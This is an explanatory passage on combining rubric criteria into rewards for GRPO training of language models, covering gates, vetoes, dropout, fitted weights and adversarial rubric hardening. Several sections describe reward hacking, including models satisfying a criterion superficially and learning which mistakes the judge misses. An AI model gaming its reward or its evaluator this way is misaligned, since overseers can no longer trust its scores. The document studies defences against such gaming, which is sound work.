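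A hard problem shows why the gate helps. Suppose the model solves it 20% of the time with a long answer and 10% of the time with a short one. At w = 0.25 without a gate, long answers earn 0.20 on average and short ones earn more, 0.10 + 0.25 = 0.35. With the gate, short answers earn only 0.10 × 1.25 = 0.125. Without the gate, long answers would earn more only if w were below 0.1. The researchers did include a reweighting baseline, but they tried no weight below 0.25, so it missed the most interesting range.

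Smaller weights might not have been enough under GRPO anyway. If all four sampled answers to a problem are wrong and two are short, their scores are w, w, 0 and 0, where w is the weight on brevity. Subtracting the mean and dividing by the sample standard deviation turns these into advantages of about +0.87 and −0.87 for any positive w. The gate gives all four answers 0, so the model learns nothing about length from problems it can't solve.

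A gate can also work in the other direction. In *BalCapRL*, Ye, Saveris and colleagues (2026) trained models to describe images and counted the score for good writing only if the caption's length was close enough to a reference caption's. They chose this over a steady length penalty because a penalty can push captions toward the reference length before the model has explored alternatives.

### Different totals with the same training signal

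Liu and colleagues also found a fault in how GRPO handles several rewards. Suppose the model writes two answers, and each can earn 1 point for correctness and 1 for format. In one case the totals are 0 and 1, and in another they are 0 and 2. GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which removes the size of the difference, as in the bicarbonate example, so the advantages are −0.71 and 0.71 in both cases. An answer that scores higher than the other on both criteria therefore gets no more reinforcement than one that scores higher on only one.

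New weights can't fix this, because with two answers any difference in total becomes ±0.71. The fault is in the algorithm. GDPO normalises each reward separately and then adds the results, so the second case gives −1.41 and 1.41. (A later step rescales the advantages across the whole batch, which keeps them distinct.)

On a test of calling software tools, this raised a small model's average accuracy from 30.2% to 32.8% and its share of correctly formatted outputs from 76.3% to 80.7%, averaged over five runs. Simply leaving out GRPO's division by the standard deviation resulted in no correctly formatted outputs.

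Separate normalisation would not solve the citation problem. If every sampled answer is wrong and the weight on citing is positive, the answers with citations still get a higher advantage. A designer who sees a model ignore one criterion should check the algorithm as well as the rubric, since either can fail on its own.

### Vetoes and caps

A veto is a stricter gate that cancels the whole score. *CARE* (2026) multiplies the ordinary rubric score by the verdicts on a set of "resist" criteria meant to block reward hacking. Each verdict is 0 or 1, so failing any of these criteria reduces the score to 0. The paper credits earlier work, including *Reinforcement Learning with Rubric Anchors* (2025), with similar vetoes. In *V-Rubrics* (2026), which trains models to answer questions about images, a confirmed pitfall cancels both the rubric credit and the credit for a correct final answer.

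In the sodium bicarbonate example, a veto on recommending the full dose would lower the harmful answer's score from 0.48 to 0, while the safe answer would keep its 0.43. But a large enough penalty would also put the harmful answer last. The rubric's weights add up to 23, so subtracting 23 points would leave any answer that recommends the full dose at zero or below. Once the right criterion exists, a veto mainly saves choosing the size of the penalty, so a fair test would compare it with a well-chosen penalty rather than with the original weights.

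Vetoes also discard information. If every sampled answer breaks the rule, all of them score 0 and GRPO gets no training signal, whereas a penalty would still give the better answers higher scores. The judge's errors matter more too, because a single wrong veto removes all credit. If a good answer has to pass five vetoes and each has an independent 4% chance of wrongly failing it, about 18% of good answers will score 0.

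Saturation is a milder change that limits how much an extreme score on one criterion can contribute. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* estimates a typical low and high score from the current group of answers and removes only the excess beyond them. If the typical high is 0.7, an answer that scores 0.95 gets little or no credit for the difference. This can stop a model from adding more and more detail to raise its score on one criterion, but capping each criterion separately can't make the value of a citation depend on whether the answer is correct.

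### Grading criteria together

The designer can also let the judge combine the criteria into an overall grade, the method that worked best for Gunjal and colleagues. A judge that takes into account why false citations are harmful could rank all four answers in the first example correctly without a formula.

Gunjal and colleagues found fixed weights brittle and hard to tune, but they compared the overall grade with only one set of hand-picked weights. They left learned weights to future work, so a sum with well-tuned weights might have done as well as the overall grade.

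*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* provides a cleaner comparison because several of its medical rewards use the same criteria and differ only in how they combine them. As before, appropriateness measures whether an answer makes the right decision for the user, and coverage is the score on detailed criteria.

| Reward | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
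| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Weighted sum, different weights | 25.3 | 32.0 |
| Groups of criteria, all required | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| One overall grade | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 |

In ProRubric, the paper's own method, a language model sorts each prompt's criteria before training into two to five groups that follow the stages of a task. In medicine, these might be ruling out emergencies, choosing tests and deciding where to send the patient. The model rewrites each group as one description and adds a clause naming a failure, such as delaying urgent care. The judge then gives a single yes or no for each group.

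Grouping criteria so that they earn credit only if all are met changes which improvements are worth making, because meeting one easy criterion more often adds almost nothing if the model rarely meets the others. For example, suppose a rubric has three criteria worth 1 point each, which the model meets independently. In a weighted sum, raising the chance of meeting one of them from 50% to 60% always adds 0.1 points on average. If all three must be met for any credit, the same improvement adds 3 × 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.243 points when the model meets each of the others 90% of the time, but only 0.003 points when it meets each of them 10% of the time.

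The study averaged each result over three runs, and the gap between 26 and about 36 is large compared with the variation between runs. However, its reweighting baseline tested only one alternative set of weights, and the failure of that set doesn't show that every reweighting would fail.

The gains also depend on the field. In science, simply grouping the criteria or asking for one grade recovered at most 3.2 points of appropriateness, compared with 7.5 for ProRubric. In medicine, putting all the criteria into a single group gave every answer the same reward in about two-thirds of the sampled sets, so the model learned nothing from those sets.

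ProRubric still left appropriateness far below the untrained model's 54.1. The scores of different groups are still added together, so adding material still raises the reward, and the trained model's answers averaged about 9,800 characters, up from 3,000 before training. A model trained to imitate the example answers released with the rubrics scored 66.3 on appropriateness, with a similar overall HealthBench score. However, imitation training lowered the larger of the two tested models' score on a science benchmark by 12 points. In this case, changing the source of the objective led to higher appropriateness than any way of combining the criteria.

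### Fitting weights to rankings

A designer can rank some answers and have a program find weights that reproduce the ranking, instead of choosing the weights by hand. OpenAI's *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (2024) breaks a safety policy into true-or-false propositions, such as "the refusal contains judgemental language". Written rules state which combinations are desirable. For a request the model should refuse, the rules might rank a short apology with a statement that it can't help highest, subtract a point for each undesirable quality, and put any answer with disallowed content last. A program fits a reward function to these rankings, and training combines this function with a reward model for helpfulness.

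*From Constitutions to Control* (2026) fits a plain weighted sum to a rubric of 329 items. The model being trained scores candidate answers on each item and ranks the answers, and the fitted coefficients become the weights. Many items describe behaviour that rarely occurs in the experiments, so the rankings contain little information about their weights. For two of the three model families, the fitted reward agreed with established reward models about as often as those models agreed with one another. This tests whether the weights are plausible more than whether they are useful in training, since established reward models may share the same faults.

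As with the coffee robot, no weights satisfy both of the conflicting comparisons about citations. If the two comparisons appear equally often, fitting gives b = 0, and citations don't affect the reward.

Adding a term that is 1 when an answer is both correct and cited solves the problem. Weights of +1 for correctness, −0.5 for citing, and +1 for the combination then reproduce the last column of the opening table. OpenAI's rules about combinations are useful for the same reason. A designer who plans to fit weights should first decide which combinations matter, because a linear fit can't add them.

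### Setting a limit on bad answers

With a constraint, the designer chooses a limit instead of a weight. In the ungated AIME runs under GRPO, between 2% and 5% of answers were too long. A designer who would accept 15% could have set that as the limit and used a multiplier to find the weight, as in the constrained training of robots. The model could then have given longer answers where they helped most.

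The 2023 method Safe RLHF takes a related approach to harmful answers. Liu and colleagues say it separates people's preferences about helpfulness from their preferences about harmlessness, then adjusts the balance between the two during training. The final policy may keep oscillating around its limits, a weakness also seen in robots, and later work has concentrated on this problem.

For citations, the designer could require that at most 1% of answers be both wrong and cited. This still needs a term for the combination, because a limit on all citations would remove the useful ones too. The limit also applies only to the average over all prompts. If one prompt in twenty asks about drug doses, the model could meet the limit while giving wrong, cited answers to 20% of those questions. A separate limit for medical prompts would prevent this.

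The judge's accuracy also matters here, because if it detects only half of the wrong answers with citations, a measured rate of 1% means a true rate of about 2%. Unlike a robot's collision count, the measured rate can stay within the limit while the model learns which mistakes the judge misses.

### New criteria during training

If a rubric omits something important, no way of combining its criteria helps. Mahmoud and colleagues mention the argument that a rubric written in advance can miss failures that appear only as the model changes. Online rubric elicitation therefore adds criteria during training, drawing them from differences between pairs of answers.

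For example, comparing the short bicarbonate answer with the long one that added a made-up drug interaction could lead to a new criterion against false claims about drugs.

If the two answers in such a comparison score differently on the existing criteria, new weights might be enough without a new criterion. The feasibility test from the diagnosis section can show whether any weights fit both this comparison and the designer's other preferences. Running it first would avoid adding unnecessary criteria.

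A rubric that keeps changing can destabilise training. *AMARIS* (2026) uses a language model to revise the rubric during training, but keeps a set of "anchor" criteria fixed. It instructs the language model to cap the total reward at 5 points, use as few criteria as possible and avoid drastic changes while the model being trained is learning well. The language model is also told to record lessons, for example that a criterion for wit encouraged sarcasm. Scores from different stages of training don't measure quite the same thing, so the designer needs a separate, fixed test to tell whether the trained model is improving.

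### Dropping criteria at random

In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) keep the same criteria and weights but change which criteria count at each training step. They argue that a fixed rubric is too easy to exploit. For example, a model can satisfy "well organised" on every prompt by opening with a neat bulleted summary, whatever the rest of the answer contains.

In one method, a program ignores a random share of the criteria, usually 30% or 50%, but keeps at least three. It ignores the same criteria for every answer to a prompt, so the answers' scores remain comparable. This needs no extra calls to the judge.

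Suppose two answers each score 4 points above their group's average. One gets its lead from a single criterion worth 4 points, and the other from four criteria worth 1 point each. If each criterion has a 50% chance of being left out, both leads average 2 points, but the first has a standard deviation of 2 points and the second has a standard deviation of 1. The extra noise should make a model slower to learn tricks that exploit one criterion, although the researchers offer this only as an intuition.

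Dropout hardly changes what the reward favours, because the average leads stay in the same order. It can slow reward hacking, but it can't resolve a contradiction like the one over citations.

The researchers trained models on medical and science prompts with a weaker judge, then scored them on other benchmarks with a stronger one. For the largest model (8 billion parameters), dropping half the criteria raised the average late-training score from 28.2 to 30.1 in medicine and from 50.4 to 57.4 in science. The best scores earlier in training were close with and without dropout. In science, the run without dropout peaked at 67.5, about ten points above the late average with dropout. A designer who can check progress with a stronger judge might therefore gain more by stopping training at the peak.

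Nearly every result comes from a single training run. The researchers repeated one medical run with a 4-billion-parameter model, and it scored 26.2 the first time and 23.1 the second. The run without dropout scored 23.2, so the benefit of dropout in that case could be chance. The 7-point gain in science is harder to attribute to chance.

Their reweighting baseline was POW3R, which gives more weight to criteria on which the sampled answers differ. It scored 27.0 in medicine, below the ordinary rubric's 28.2. But they ran it at its default settings and without two parts of the original method, so it was not well tuned.

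A variant called block dropout removes similar criteria together. If two criteria state the same requirement and each has a 50% chance of removal, both disappear 25% of the time. Removing them as a block raises that chance to 50%. With half the criteria dropped, block dropout scored between 0.8 and 2.8 points higher than ordinary dropout in all six combinations of field and model size.

### Attacking the rubric before training

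Some rubric faults are easier to find before training. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) has several language models write rubrics for the same question, keeps the criteria that most of them agree on and removes duplicates. It also checks that the reference answer meets every essential criterion, since a failure suggests a mistake in the rubric. These steps remove bad criteria, but a majority vote can discard an important one that only one model proposed.

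Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Armor*, look for missing criteria more directly. Their system, RubricArmor, repeats the following steps for each question:

1. An attacker, which is a language model, writes an answer that should meet every criterion but has a serious defect.
2. The judge checks that the answer gets full marks.
3. The language model behind the attacker, now acting as a quality checker, confirms that the defect is real and makes the answer substantially worse.
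4. The same model revises the rubric to catch the defect.
5. The system keeps the revision if the bad answer now fails at least one criterion and a reviewing model approves the change.

The system stops after seven rounds, or after three in a row without an accepted revision. In one example, the rubric only required the capital of France, so an answer that named Paris but placed it in Asia got full marks. The revised rubric also required the correct location.

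The researchers measured rubric quality by how often a rubric gave the better of two answers the higher score. Rubrics written directly by a language model did this 70.1% of the time, compared with 74.0% for the best earlier method and 77.1% for RubricArmor. When the attacker only described possible defects and didn't write an answer, accuracy fell to 71.7%, so most of the benefit came from testing the rubric on actual answers. In one set of tests, the average number of criteria rose only from 4.36 to 4.66, which suggests that the revisions mostly sharpened existing criteria.

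The researchers then used these rubrics to train three small models on 2,000 user queries. RubricArmor gave the best result in 13 of 15 comparisons, but its lead varied. On a benchmark that corrects for answer length, it raised one model's win rate against a reference from 15.6% to 24.3%, while the best rival method reached 22.8%. For another model, RubricArmor reached 42.4% and the best rival reached 42.2%.

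The study gave all the criteria equal weight and did not test reweighting. This omission matters less here than in the other studies, because no positive weights can rank a good answer above a bad one that gets full marks. Each successful attack therefore shows that the rubric needs different criteria. The finding still depends on the quality checker, whose mistakes can end up in the revised rubric.
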